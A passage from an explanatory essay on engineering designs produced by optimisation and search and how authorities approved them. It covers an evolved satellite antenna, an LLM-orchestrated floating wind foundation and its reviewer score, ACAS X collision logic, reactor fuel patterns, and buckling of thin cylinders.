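The satellites went into orbit on March 22, 2006, each with one evolved antenna and one helical antenna. In *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*, Webb, Carlisle and Slavin compare the evolved antenna to "a small tree made from a bent paper clip". It was simpler to build because its wire was soldered directly to the connector above a plain aluminium plate, while the helical antenna needed a printed circuit board and electrical components to match it to the cable.

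Linden and colleagues report that efficiency on a mock-up of the satellite was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The mission's communications lead said in a company announcement, published by Microwave Journal, that he would have specified evolved antennas for all six positions if he had known about the method.

The antenna was unconventional, and Lohn and colleagues thought an expert would probably not have drawn a shape like it. They don't identify any handbook rule that it broke, and it certainly broke no binding requirement. NASA was both customer and judge, on an uncrewed mission meant to try new technology. It approved the antenna after qualification testing, but this was not certification by an independent authority.

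The satellites completed their planned 90 days, and NASA decommissioned them on June 30, 2006. That is good evidence that an evolved part can survive a launch and work in orbit for three months. But Bracket F would have to last for decades, and if its thickness clause guards against corrosion, three months of use would reveal very little.

### A foundation for a 20 MW wind turbine

The second case is a much larger structure, a floating steel foundation for a 20 MW offshore wind turbine. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Zhejiang University that designed it. A large language model (a program trained on text) ran the process. It turned written requirements into a specification, chose which engineering program to run next, and responded when a program crashed or a design exceeded a limit. Conventional engineering software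 did the structural calculations.

The design went through three main steps:

1. *Layout.* Topology optimisation decided where the steel should go. The program removed material from lightly stressed parts of the available space and put it back where stress was high. It repeated this until the structure's stiffness stopped improving for the permitted amount of material.
2. *Scaling.* The system enlarged the layout to suit a 20 MW turbine. It kept the vertical dimensions and multiplied the horizontal ones by roughly the square root of the ratio of the two power ratings. Starting from a 5 MW platform, for example, this would double the widths. A further calculation then adjusted the multiplier.
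3. *Sizing.* Particle swarm optimisation chose the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes. It works with a population of candidates, each of which moves towards the best design it has found so far and the best that any of the others has found. The system ran this for 100 generations.

Despite having "evolutionary" in its name, the layout method gradually reshapes a single design, whereas the search for bracket F bred candidates. Particle swarm optimisation is closer to evolutionary search because it compares many candidates, though it moves them towards good designs instead of breeding them.

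The sizing step searched for the lightest design that met the limits in the design codes. The platform could not tilt by more than 5° on average or 10° at any time in operation. No member could be loaded beyond its permitted strength, and the structure's natural frequency had to avoid the frequencies at which the rotor would shake it. Calculated fatigue damage over the 25-year design life could be at most one third of the amount that would cause failure, so the welds needed a calculated life of at least 75 years.

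The resulting foundation is the equivalent of bracket E, because the search included the code limits. It differs from an earlier human design but follows the rules that Yu and colleagues gave the system. They compare it with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project on which more than 200 researchers and engineers had worked for two years. The new foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, against 278 for TuQiang. This saves 8.1%, or 450 tonnes for a 20 MW turbine.

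The estimated cost also falls by 8.1%, from 19,800 to 18,197 yuan per kilowatt. This almost exactly matches the reduction in steel weight, which suggests the cost estimate simply scales with weight. If so, the lower cost isn't a separate achievement. Detailed design could also add steel, since the system doesn't yet produce weld maps or plans for lifting the structure in a shipyard.

### Three rounds of questions

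Yu and colleagues sent their highest-scoring candidate to the China Classification Society (CCS) for approval in principle. The submission included drawings, stability and strength calculations, motion analyses and the mooring design. A panel of experts then asked three rounds of questions. The first round covered the overall design and its stability, the second its strength, fatigue life and compliance with the codes, and the third its moorings and behaviour in extreme weather.

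The system had logged every calculation, so when the panel questioned a result, the team could trace it to the step that produced it. They report that this made their replies much faster. Such a log would help with any design found by automated search, because the engineers may not remember why a particular dimension came out as it did.

The panel suggested improvements to the design the system had produced, and the team responded with further analyses and revisions before CCS issued the approval. The main text of the paper doesn't say what changed, whether people or the system made the changes, or whether the team scored the revised design again, so it is unclear how closely the approved design matches the one the search produced.

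CCS found that the concept met the relevant code requirements and was sound enough to proceed to detailed design. Detailed design, inspection during fabrication and final approval were still to come. Yu and colleagues say that studying breaking waves and other severe local loads requires tests in a wave basin or simulations that take a great deal of computing, and that any claim about surviving typhoons requires a full-scale prototype.

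### Does the automated reviewer predict approval?

Yu and colleagues also claim that their system can now explore thousands of designs without submitting each one for approval, which would matter more to certifiers than the steel saving. Its "Automated Reviewer" scores each candidate out of 100, and the search could stop only when a candidate scored at least 85 overall and at least 60 in each of five categories. The submitted design scored 91, and CCS approved it. They conclude that the threshold is a "faithful predictor" of professional regulatory judgement.

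One approval can't support that conclusion, because they submitted one design from above the threshold and none from below it. If CCS would also have approved a design with a score of 70, then a design doesn't need to reach 85 to be approved. And if CCS would refuse half of all designs that score above 85, a single submission would still have a 50% chance of approval.

The code limits are a simpler explanation for the approval. The system could select only designs that met the limits on strength, fatigue and tilt in simulation, and CCS then examined many of the same matters. A design that met those limits might well have passed even if nobody had scored it.

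The score itself mostly measures economy. Steel consumption carries 30% of the weight and cost another 25%, while capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life carry 15% each. These two invented platforms both satisfy the code limits:

| Platform | Capacity | Steel | Cost | Construction | Fatigue life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, with a modest fatigue life | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 60 | 89.75 |
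| Heavy, with a long fatigue life | 95 | 65 | 65 | 95 | 100 | 79.25 |

The light platform passes and the heavy one fails, although a classification society would have no safety reason to reject a platform for using more steel. If cost simply follows the weight of steel, the score also counts nearly the same thing twice.

The threshold of 85 is also a poor guide to approval because Yu and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of scores among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review. About nine in ten of those approved projects therefore scored below it. A design that scores 85 is unusually good by the reviewer's own measures, but a lower score does not suggest that a regulator would refuse the design.

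The researchers also tested the reviewer on a set of real floating wind projects. They scored the projects a second time against rules from DNV, a Norwegian classification society, and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 would mean both methods ranked the projects in the same order, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. The researchers produced both sets of scores using the same five categories, so the comparison shows that two of their own methods broadly agree. It doesn't include a regulator's decision on any design.

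It's also unclear how many projects the comparison covers. The paper gives the number as 11 in some places and "more than 11" in others. It reports close agreement for 89% of projects, which is impossible with 11, since nine would be 82% and ten would be 91%. Eight out of nine is 89%. The correlation gives the same hint. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the difference between a project's two ranks. With nine projects and squared differences adding up to 34, ρ is 0.717. With 11 projects and no ties, the nearest possible value is 0.718. The authors may have left two projects out of these figures, though ties or a different way of counting could also explain them. With so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

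A fair test would be to submit several designs from both sides of the threshold to reviewers who did not know the scores. This would be expensive, but a few designs that meet every code limit and score around 70 would be especially informative. If CCS approved them as readily as the first design, the score would add nothing to the code checks.

### What aircraft certification would add

Airbus used topology optimisation to design ribs for the leading edge of the A380's wing, and the European and US authorities certified the aircraft in December 2006. But the certificates don't show what either authority asked about the ribs, and they aren't evidence that the ribs broke a rule.

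Suppose a company redesigns a pump bracket as a set of branching struts and prints it from aluminium powder. Under US regulations, the company would have to satisfy the FAA about the material and the manufacturing process, as well as carry out the strength tests that new structure typically requires.

Under section 25.603, the company must show by experience or tests that the material is suitable and durable, allowing for conditions such as temperature and humidity. Section 25.605 requires a manufacturing method that consistently produces sound structure, and a new method needs its own test programme. Section 25.609 requires protection against corrosion and other deterioration, and drainage where necessary. Narrow gaps between struts could trap water, so the printed bracket might be harder to protect than a plain one.

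The process also affects how much stress the designer may allow. Under section 25.613, the company must test enough material to set its strength values statistically. If the bracket alone carries the load and its failure would destroy the assembly's integrity, at least 99% of the material must be stronger than the chosen value, with 95% confidence. If other members could take over the load, the 99% requirement drops to 90%.

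This is serious for a design with almost no margin. Suppose the company's milled aluminium has an average strength of 280 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa. If its strength is normally distributed, 99% of it is stronger than about 257 MPa. For printed aluminium with the same average but a standard deviation of 15 MPa, that figure is only about 245 MPa. The 95% confidence requirement would lower both figures further. A peak stress of 248 MPa, like bracket F's, might be acceptable in the milled metal but would be too high in the printed metal, even with an identical shape.

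### Why a precedent may be hard to find

Applicants usually don't have to disclose how they found a shape, so an evolved part could have received an equivalent-safety finding without any public sign that it was evolved. The lack of a known precedent for bracket F therefore doesn't show that an authority would reject it.

Engineers who know about a binding limit also have good reason to build it into the search, as the Zhejiang team did with its code limits, because the resulting design then needs no special permission.

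## Aircraft collision logic and reactor fuel patterns

In aircraft collision avoidance and reactor fuel arrangement, authorities already accept results that a program found by optimising a score. Experts in both fields once relied on their own rules. The designers of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, used dynamic programming, which is automated search but not evolutionary. To arrange fuel in nuclear reactors, engineers can use genetic algorithms, among other methods.

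### The hand-written rules of TCAS II

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide have to carry a collision avoidance system, and for decades that has meant TCAS II. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If one comes too close, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe its basic logic:

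1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines to estimate the time to closest approach and the distance at that point. If both are small, issue an advisory.
2. Calculate a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and choose the one that gives more separation.
3. Choose the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

Engineers added many more rules to cope with sensor errors, slow pilots and encounters with several aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's order to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other pilot was following a TCAS advisory to descend, and the logic did not allow TCAS to reverse its advisories, which would have saved both aircraft. Engineers later modified the logic to handle that situation.

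*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the FAA, says that TCAS contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". The bracket's 2.0 mm clause has the same problem, but the ACAS X designers could work around it because they knew the rules' overall purpose. They wanted few near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and few unnecessary advisories. Both can be counted, so a program could optimise for them directly.

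### A table computed backwards

The designers divided the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, each a combination of the aircraft's positions and speeds. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to others in the next second, depending on the advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty and an advisory a small one, with further penalties for reversing or strengthening an advisory. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of possible collision, recording for each state the action with the lowest expected penalty. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the current state once a second and looks up the action in the table.

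Here is an invented example with two decisions. Two aircraft are at the same height, 20 seconds from a possible collision. An advisory costs 100 and a near collision costs 10,000. If the system alerts now, a 0.5% chance of a near collision remains. It could also wait ten seconds:

- There is a 70% chance that the aircraft drift apart in height. The risk is then 0.1%, and an advisory would not reduce it.
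- There is a 30% chance that they stay level. The risk is then 20% without an advisory and 2% with one.

The program works out the later decision first. If the aircraft have stayed level, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 20% of 10,000, or 2,000, while an advisory has one of 100 plus 2% of 10,000, or 300, so the program would alert. If they have drifted apart, it would do nothing, with a penalty of 10. Waiting therefore has an average penalty of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 300 = 97, compared with 100 + 50 = 150 for alerting now. The second row below repeats the calculation with a higher penalty for a near collision.

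| Cost of a near collision | Alert now | Wait ten seconds | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 97 | Wait |
| 100,000 | 600 | 700 | Alert now |

Waiting cuts the number of advisories by 70% but raises the chance of a near collision from 0.5% to 0.67%. The entry changes when the penalty for a near collision is more than about 410 times the penalty for an advisory. People have to choose the ratio between these penalties because it can't be derived mathematically, just as engineers chose the bracket's penalty of 10 points per MPa.

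The real table also delays some advisories when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, because it may soon become clearer which one will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### Millions of simulated encounters

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) explains that much of the proof of safety has to come from simulation because flight tests can cover relatively few encounters. The ACAS X team replayed radar tracks from more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory. It also generated encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, simulated particular procedures with pilot errors added, and used deliberately difficult cases. After each of six rounds, experts reviewed the results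 and asked for changes to the logic.

The 2012 paper reports that ACAS X issued 40% fewer advisories than TCAS. It gives the safety improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The risk ratio, which is the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it, was 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. The ACAS X ratio was 54% of the TCAS ratio, a reduction of about 46%, so the 54% figure seems to be the risk that remained.

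ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, issuing 10,363 advisories compared with 7,580. The designers had left these approaches out of the optimisation model because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. The optimisation therefore did not reward good performance on them, just as the search for bracket F did not reward resistance to corrosion. The team found the weakness because its tests included parallel approaches.

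*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) includes later figures, which the FAA presented that year. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for airliners.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions per million, TCAS | Near collisions per million, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory airspace model | 5,956,128 | 218 | 174 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 436 | 363 | 17% |
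| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 | 54% |

The simulations produced enough near collisions to measure the rate directly, which is impossible in a test campaign without failures. With 75 million encounters, chance has little effect on the result. The bigger uncertainty is whether the simulated pilots and encounters resemble real ones. The spread from 17% to 54% shows how much the choice of encounters matters.

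The FAA planned a first flight test of the new logic for 2013, using existing TCAS hardware. Aircraft would fly pre-planned encounters to check that the logic behaved as it had in simulation and that pilots found the advisories acceptable. Such a test can expose errors in the simulation but can't measure how often near collisions happen.

### Searching for failures

Random simulation rarely produces the strangest encounters, so Lee and colleagues searched for them using a method called adaptive stress testing. A program controls the random events in a simulation, here the manoeuvres that pilots make when no advisory is active. It receives a reward for causing a near collision and a larger one if the events leading to it are more probable, so the search favours plausible failures.

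The researchers tested a prototype of ACAS X with two aircraft from 100 starting positions and found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the program was steering the aircraft towards near collisions.

In some of the three-aircraft cases, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two and none gained vertical separation, because the coordination method was designed for pairs of aircraft. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

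Lee and colleagues also ran TCAS and ACAS X side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. The search for each system's failures used 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 starting positions, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22. In one of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the conflict because it alerted both aircraft earlier. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories but leaves less time when an aircraft climbs or descends very fast. The worked example has the same trade-off.

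### Fifteen billion counterexamples

Simulation and failure search both examine samples. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) wanted to check every point in the table. For each advisory, they worked out the region around the aircraft in which following that advisory could not lead to a near collision. They proved this for aircraft flying on straight horizontal paths and checked the proof with a theorem-proving program. A computer then compared those regions with the advisory at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 points.

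When the model allowed pilots three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or unsafe under every advisory. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where a different advisory would have been provably safer.

In one of these, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same speed. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and will pass each other in about 22 seconds. With no advisory, there would be roughly 1,000 feet between them when they pass. The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, but the other aircraft keeps descending and is 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting height when they pass, 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the problem to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the development team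 began improving.

A counterexample does not necessarily mean a failure in flight, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can change its advice a second later. The comparison also left out the system's in-flight corrections, such as those near the ground, and the advisories between the table's points. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extended the proofs to encounters in which both pilots make their own decisions, but still describes direct verification of the full system as infeasible.

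Each kind of evidence made up for a weakness in another. Simulation measured the overall risk, failure search found specific dangerous sequences, and the table check covered every point under simplified assumptions. None of these methods explains why a particular table entry has the value it does, and the authorities did not insist on an explanation.

### From a table to approved equipment

RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X on September 20, 2018. The European standards body EUROCAE published a matching standard, and in 2019 it announced *ED-256 Ch. 1*, a revision to correct problems found in the first implementations. The FAA's standard for the equipment, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020.

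The table comes with the standard, so manufacturers need not repeat the optimisation. They write a fairly small amount of code to read the table and can check that code against a set of test encounters. This helps with the difficulty that evolved software normally faces, because programmers can trace their code to a published standard even if nobody can explain an individual entry. According to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a missing or incorrect advisory counts as a hazardous failure, and software that could cause one without warning the crew must meet the second-highest level of DO-178C.

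Maggard also reported that by September 2023 the FAA had approved no equipment under TSO-C219, and nobody had applied. The standard's acceptance is therefore little evidence of how the system performs in service. In November 2024, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* gave operators guidance on both the old and new systems, and AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* said that ACAS X was optional and would probably enter use over the next few years. In RTCA's *FAA Status Report* (2026), the entry for the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft lists a standard for detect-and-avoid equipment, signed in February 2026.

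The US operating rule for airlines already allowed a system equivalent to TCAS II, so ACAS Xa could satisfy it. The European rule required version 7.1 of the collision logic, which is the hand-written one, so in 2023 an airline there could not use ACAS Xa instead. The International Civil Aviation Organization had already accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative in an amendment published in November 2022, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The EU cited that change when it amended its own rule in February 2025, according to the text on EUR-Lex. This comes close to a computed design breaking a binding requirement, but the authorities changed the requirement for everybody rather than exempting one applicant.

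### Arranging the fuel in a reactor

A large pressurised water reactor holds about 150 to 200 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of uranium rods. Every 18 months or so, the operator replaces roughly a third of them and moves many of the others. The arrangement affects how long the reactor can run and how evenly it produces power. If one spot produces too much, the fuel there could overheat in an accident.

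Thirty different fuel assemblies can fill thirty positions in a reactor core in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, far too many to try. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025), a review of the field, engineers conventionally choose an arrangement by combining physics programs with their own judgement, heuristic rules and optimisation algorithms.

In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is a list of which assembly goes in each place. Crossover must use every assembly exactly once, because the plant operator has only one of each. Suppose two parents have the orders A B C D E and C E A B D. Joining the first two places of the first parent to the last three of the second gives A B A B D, which repeats A and B and leaves out C and E. The program can instead keep A B from the first parent and add the missing assemblies in the second parent's order, giving A B C E D. A typical fitness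 function rewards a long period between refuellings and subtracts a penalty when the calculated power peak is too high.

Later methods are meant to reduce the time it takes to calculate the physics of each pattern. The review describes one study that used support vector regression, a statistical learning method, to evaluate patterns quickly, and another that developed a neural network for the same purpose. *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions* (2025) cites work that combined a genetic algorithm with a neural network to choose refuelling patterns, and work that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to design individual assemblies.

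Fuel designers also have placement guidelines, such as keeping fresh assemblies apart because they produce the most power. If a search program puts two fresh assemblies side by side, the designer can use the approved calculation to check whether the power peak stays within the licensed limit. Neutron-absorbing material in the fuel, or heavily used assemblies around the pair, might keep the peak low enough. The guideline's purpose is well understood, and the calculation directly evaluates the hazard the guideline is meant to prevent.

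One major placement rule did fall out of favour in this way, although engineers made the change largely without search programs. Many early reactors had fresh fuel at the edge of the core, which helped to even out the power but let more neutrons escape and strike the steel vessel. Operators later moved fresh fuel inwards, put used fuel at the edge, and controlled the higher power peaks with absorbers. It is harder to find a case where a licensed reactor ran a pattern that came from a search program and broke a named placement rule. Operators need no permission to ignore a guideline, so the licensing record may not show when they have done so.

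### Approving the method instead of the pattern

In the United States, the NRC does not normally approve each fuel pattern individually. It approves the methods for analysing patterns and the limits that they must meet:

1. A fuel supplier or operator submits its analysis method, including comparisons between its calculations and measurements. The NRC reviews it and sets conditions on its use.
2. The plant's licence sets limits on operation. Since 1988, under Generic Letter 88-16, operators have been able to move limits that vary between refuellings into a separate report. They calculate these limits with approved methods and send the report to the NRC.
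3. For each new pattern, the operator checks that the important quantities stay within the values assumed in the plant's accident analyses.
4. If one falls outside, the operator changes the pattern or repeats the affected analysis. A regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, determines whether the change needs the NRC's approval first.

In this invented check, a search program has proposed two patterns:

| Quantity | Limit | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
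|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the hottest rod, relative to the average | At most 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Shutdown margin | At least 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Adjacent fresh assemblies | No licensed limit | 2 | 0 |

Shutdown margin is how far below a self-sustaining chain reaction the control rods can hold the reactor, even with the most effective rod stuck out of the core. Pattern 1 breaks the placement rule but passes, while Pattern 2 follows the rule but fails because its power peak is too high.

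The search program needs no approval as long as an approved method checks the final pattern. A designer can use a fast neural network to sort through thousands of candidates, and if its estimates are poor, the approved calculation should catch the bad patterns. But that calculation is reliable only for the fuel types and conditions for which engineers have validated it. A search might favour patterns whose power peak the calculation underestimates, so the limits need an allowance for that error.

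After refuelling, the operator compares predictions with measurements, first at low power and then at intervals throughout the cycle. If the measured power distribution differs too much from the calculated one, the operator has to investigate and may have to reduce power.

### What bracket F lacks

ACAS X is a single table that could fly on thousands of aircraft, so a huge test campaign for it makes sense. A fuel pattern serves one reactor for one cycle, and repeating such a campaign for each pattern would be impractical. Validating the method once and using it for every pattern takes less work. Authorities may or may not be able to approve methods for evolved structures in the same way, but both cases depended on conditions that bracket F doesn't fully meet.

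The first is a good model of the environment. Radar data show how aircraft fly, and reactor measurements show whether the physics calculations were right. The simulation of bracket F may predict stress just as well, but it leaves out corrosion, and running it more times would not fix that.

Both cases also had measurable limits on the hazard itself. Engineers can count near collisions and calculate the power of the hottest rod, so they could set aside rules about when to alert pilots or where to put fresh fuel. The company has no such measure to replace the 2.0 mm clause.

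Brackets are also harder to monitor. Aircraft transmit data about collision advisories to the ground, and reactor operators measure power distribution while the fuel is in use, but a crack or corrosion in a bracket may stay hidden until the next inspection. An airline can load a corrected table without changing the code, and a reactor operator can reduce power, but replacing a bracket across a fleet could take months.

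Finally, collision avoidance systems back up pilots and air traffic controllers, and reactors have separate protection systems that shut them down. If bracket F is the only thing holding up the pump, it has no comparable safeguard.

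## Experiments on shells and laminates that depart from design rules

The company can't devise an experiment to test the 2.0 mm clause on bracket F, because nobody knows what the clause prevents. Engineers who build rocket bodies, tanks and other thin cylinders have a rule they understand better. They assume a cylinder under compression will buckle at a fraction of its calculated load, because no real cylinder is perfectly round. Researchers can therefore build a shape that departs from the rule, measure its flaws and load it until it collapses.

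### Why thin cylinders buckle early

Picture an aluminium cylinder with a radius of 1 m and a wall 2 mm thick, standing on end with a load spread evenly around its top edge. If the load is too great, the wall suddenly folds into a pattern of inward and outward waves. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) gives the load at which this happens, per unit of circumference, as

*N* = *k*π²*D*/*L*²,

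where *L* is the length of the cylinder and *D* is the bending stiffness of its wall. The coefficient *k* depends on the pattern of waves. For a perfect cylinder,

*k* = *q* + 12*Z*²/(π⁴*q*), with *q* = *m*²(1 + β²)².

Here *m* is the number of half-waves along the length, β describes the proportions of each buckle, and *Z* depends on the cylinder's dimensions. The first term comes from the wall's resistance to bending, which is high when the waves are short. The second comes from its resistance to stretching, which is high when they are long. The cylinder buckles in the pattern with the lowest *k*, and finding that minimum leads to the classical formula for the buckling stress:

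σ = *Et* / [*r*√(3(1 − ν²))] ≈ 0.605 *Et*/*r*,

where *r* is the radius, *t* is the wall thickness and *E* is the stiffness of the material. Poisson's ratio, ν, measures how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed, and is about 0.3 for most metals. With *E* at 70,000 MPa, the aluminium cylinder should buckle at 85 MPa, or a total load of about 1,060 kN.

The pattern affects *k* only through *q*, and many combinations of long, short, wide and narrow buckles have nearly the same *q*. A perfect cylinder can therefore buckle in many ways at almost the same load, and a slight flaw can trigger one of them at a lower load. NASA reports that some cylinders in early tests buckled at 10% of the calculated load, and that results for supposedly identical cylinders varied widely even when the same researcher tested them.

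The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how much a flaw costs when its shape matches a buckling pattern. If γ is the actual buckling load divided by the calculated one, and ε is the height of the flaw divided by the wall thickness, his result for metals rearranges to

(1 − γ)² = 2.48 εγ.

On a cylinder 2 m across, a flaw of 0.2 mm, a tenth of the wall thickness, cuts the load to 61% of the calculated value, and a flaw of 1.15 mm cuts it to 32%.

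### A factor from old tests

Designers in the 1960s could not measure and analyse the flaws in every cylinder. NASA instead collected test results and fitted a curve that lay below most of them. The designer reads a knockdown factor from the curve and multiplies the calculated load by it. NASA published the method in 1965 in a monograph known as SP-8007, and the 2020 revision still gives the formula:

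γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − *e*^−φ), with φ = (1/16)√(*r*/*t*).

For the aluminium cylinder, *r*/*t* is 500, so φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32. The designer may therefore count on about 340 kN of the calculated 1,060 kN. The factor γ falls as the wall gets thinner relative to the radius, from 0.58 at an *r*/*t* of 100 to 0.22 at 1,000.

SP-8007 is a design guideline. According to its foreword, it becomes a requirement only when a programme's formal requirements specify it. An engineer on any other project may use a higher factor, but has to justify it to whoever approves the structure.

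Most of the evidence behind the curve comes from about 200 compression tests and 145 bending tests done between 1928 and 1960. Until around 1950, few experimenters realised how much small flaws mattered, so the quality of their specimens varied. NASA says specimens in precise modern tests often reach 70% to 90% of the calculated load. The monograph recommends a slightly modified version of the metal curve for cylinders made of layered materials. The experimental support for this comes from twelve cylinders, three made of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine made of glass fibre and epoxy.

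Cylinders with stiffening ribs are less sensitive to flaws, but the guidance on them is inconsistent. In *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, Hilburger, NASA's lead researcher on the subject, points out that the 1968 edition of SP-8007 recommended a factor of 0.75, while another NASA report of the period recommended 0.65. The two reports shared an author but drew on different sets of tests. Hilburger reviewed the tests and recommended discarding two of the sources because their results contained unexplained anomalies. One of these sources had the lowest factor in his list, 0.68. But he also found tests in which the skin had buckled between the ribs before the whole cylinder gave way, and warned that these might make the factor too high, and the rule therefore too lenient.

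### How optimisation can create a fragile structure

In the early 1970s, the British engineer J. M. T. Thompson and his colleagues argued that optimisation tends to produce structures that are sensitive to flaws. Thompson and Giles Hunt set out the case in *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974). A structure can usually buckle in several ways. An optimiser moves material to strengthen the structure against the one that happens at the lowest load, which weakens it against the others. It stops when two or more happen at the same load. These ways of buckling can then reinforce each other, and a small flaw weakens the structure much more.

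A thin tube used as a strut illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the search must use a fixed length and a fixed amount of metal, so it can only choose the radius, and a wider tube has a thinner wall. The whole tube can bow sideways, or its wall can crumple. With *A* as the area of metal in the cross-section, the two buckling loads are

*P*(bow) = π²*EAr*²/(2*L*²) and *P*(wall) = 0.605 *EA*²/(2π*r*²).

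Widening the tube raises the first load and lowers the second. A search that scores each tube by the smaller load will converge to the radius where the two loads are equal.

No real tube is perfectly straight. If the middle is out of line by a distance *d*, a load *P* magnifies that to *d*/[1 − *P*/*P*(bow)], and the bending adds to the compression on one side. The tube fails when the compression on that side reaches the stress at which the wall crumples, so

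*P* × {1 + (2*d*/*r*)/[1 − *P*/*P*(bow)]} = *P*(wall).

In this invented example, the best perfect tube carries 100 kN:

| Radius compared with the optimum | Bowing load (kN) | Wall load (kN) | Strength if straight (kN) | Strength if *d* is 1% of radius (kN) | Strength if *d* is 5% of radius (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% narrower | 81 | 123 | 81 | 78 | 70 |
| Optimum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 73 |
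| 10% wider | 121 | 83 | 83 | 78 | 67 |

A bow of 1% reduces the strength of the optimum tube by 13% and that of the narrower one by less than 4%. The optimum is still the strongest of the three, but its lead over the narrower tube shrinks from 23% to 11%, and then to 4% with the larger bow. If a designer set the allowable load 10% below the calculated strength, either of the other tubes would be safe, but the optimum would have an allowable load of 90 kN and fail at 87 kN.

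When the two buckling loads are equal, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)² = (2*d*/*r*)*p*, where *p* is the tube's strength as a fraction of a perfect tube's. This has the same form as Koiter's result for cylinders. In both cases, for small flaws, the loss of strength grows roughly with the square root of the flaw's size, so making the tube four times straighter only halves the loss. The tube calculation leaves out dents in the wall, which would weaken the tube further.

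Thompson's argument applies to both gradient methods and evolutionary search because it depends on what the score measures. Here the score was the strength of a perfect tube. A search that also scored flawed tubes would at least account for the strength lost to flaws.

### Wavy cylinders from an evolutionary search

At the California Institute of Technology, Xin Ning and Sergio Pellegrino used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a wavy cross-section to replace the circular one in cylindrical shells (*Imperfection-insensitive axially loaded thin cylindrical shells*, 2015). The details are in Ning's doctoral thesis, *Imperfection Insensitive Thin Shells* (2015). Each shell was carbon fibre and epoxy, 70 mm long and 70 mm across, with a wall 0.18 mm thick. A smooth curve through a set of control points defined the cross-section, and the search could move each point up to 1.5 mm inwards or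 outwards.

The program scored each candidate in four steps:

1. Calculate the buckling load of the perfect shape and the pattern in which it first buckles.
2. Make two flawed copies by adding that pattern to the shape, once with each sign, at a height equal to the wall thickness.
3. Calculate the buckling loads of both copies.
4. Take the lowest of the three loads as the score.

Each generation had eight candidates, and the best four became the parents of the next. The search ran for 150 generations of about an hour each. The engineers who evolved the ST5 antenna had also simulated small construction errors and kept the worst score.

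| Cross-section | Load if perfect (kN) | Lowest load with flaw (kN) | Knockdown factor | Critical stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 29 |
| Wavy, 11 control points per quarter | 11.02 | 10.15 | 0.92 | 225 |
| Wavy, 16 control points per quarter | 14.98 | 14.90 | 0.99 | 310 |

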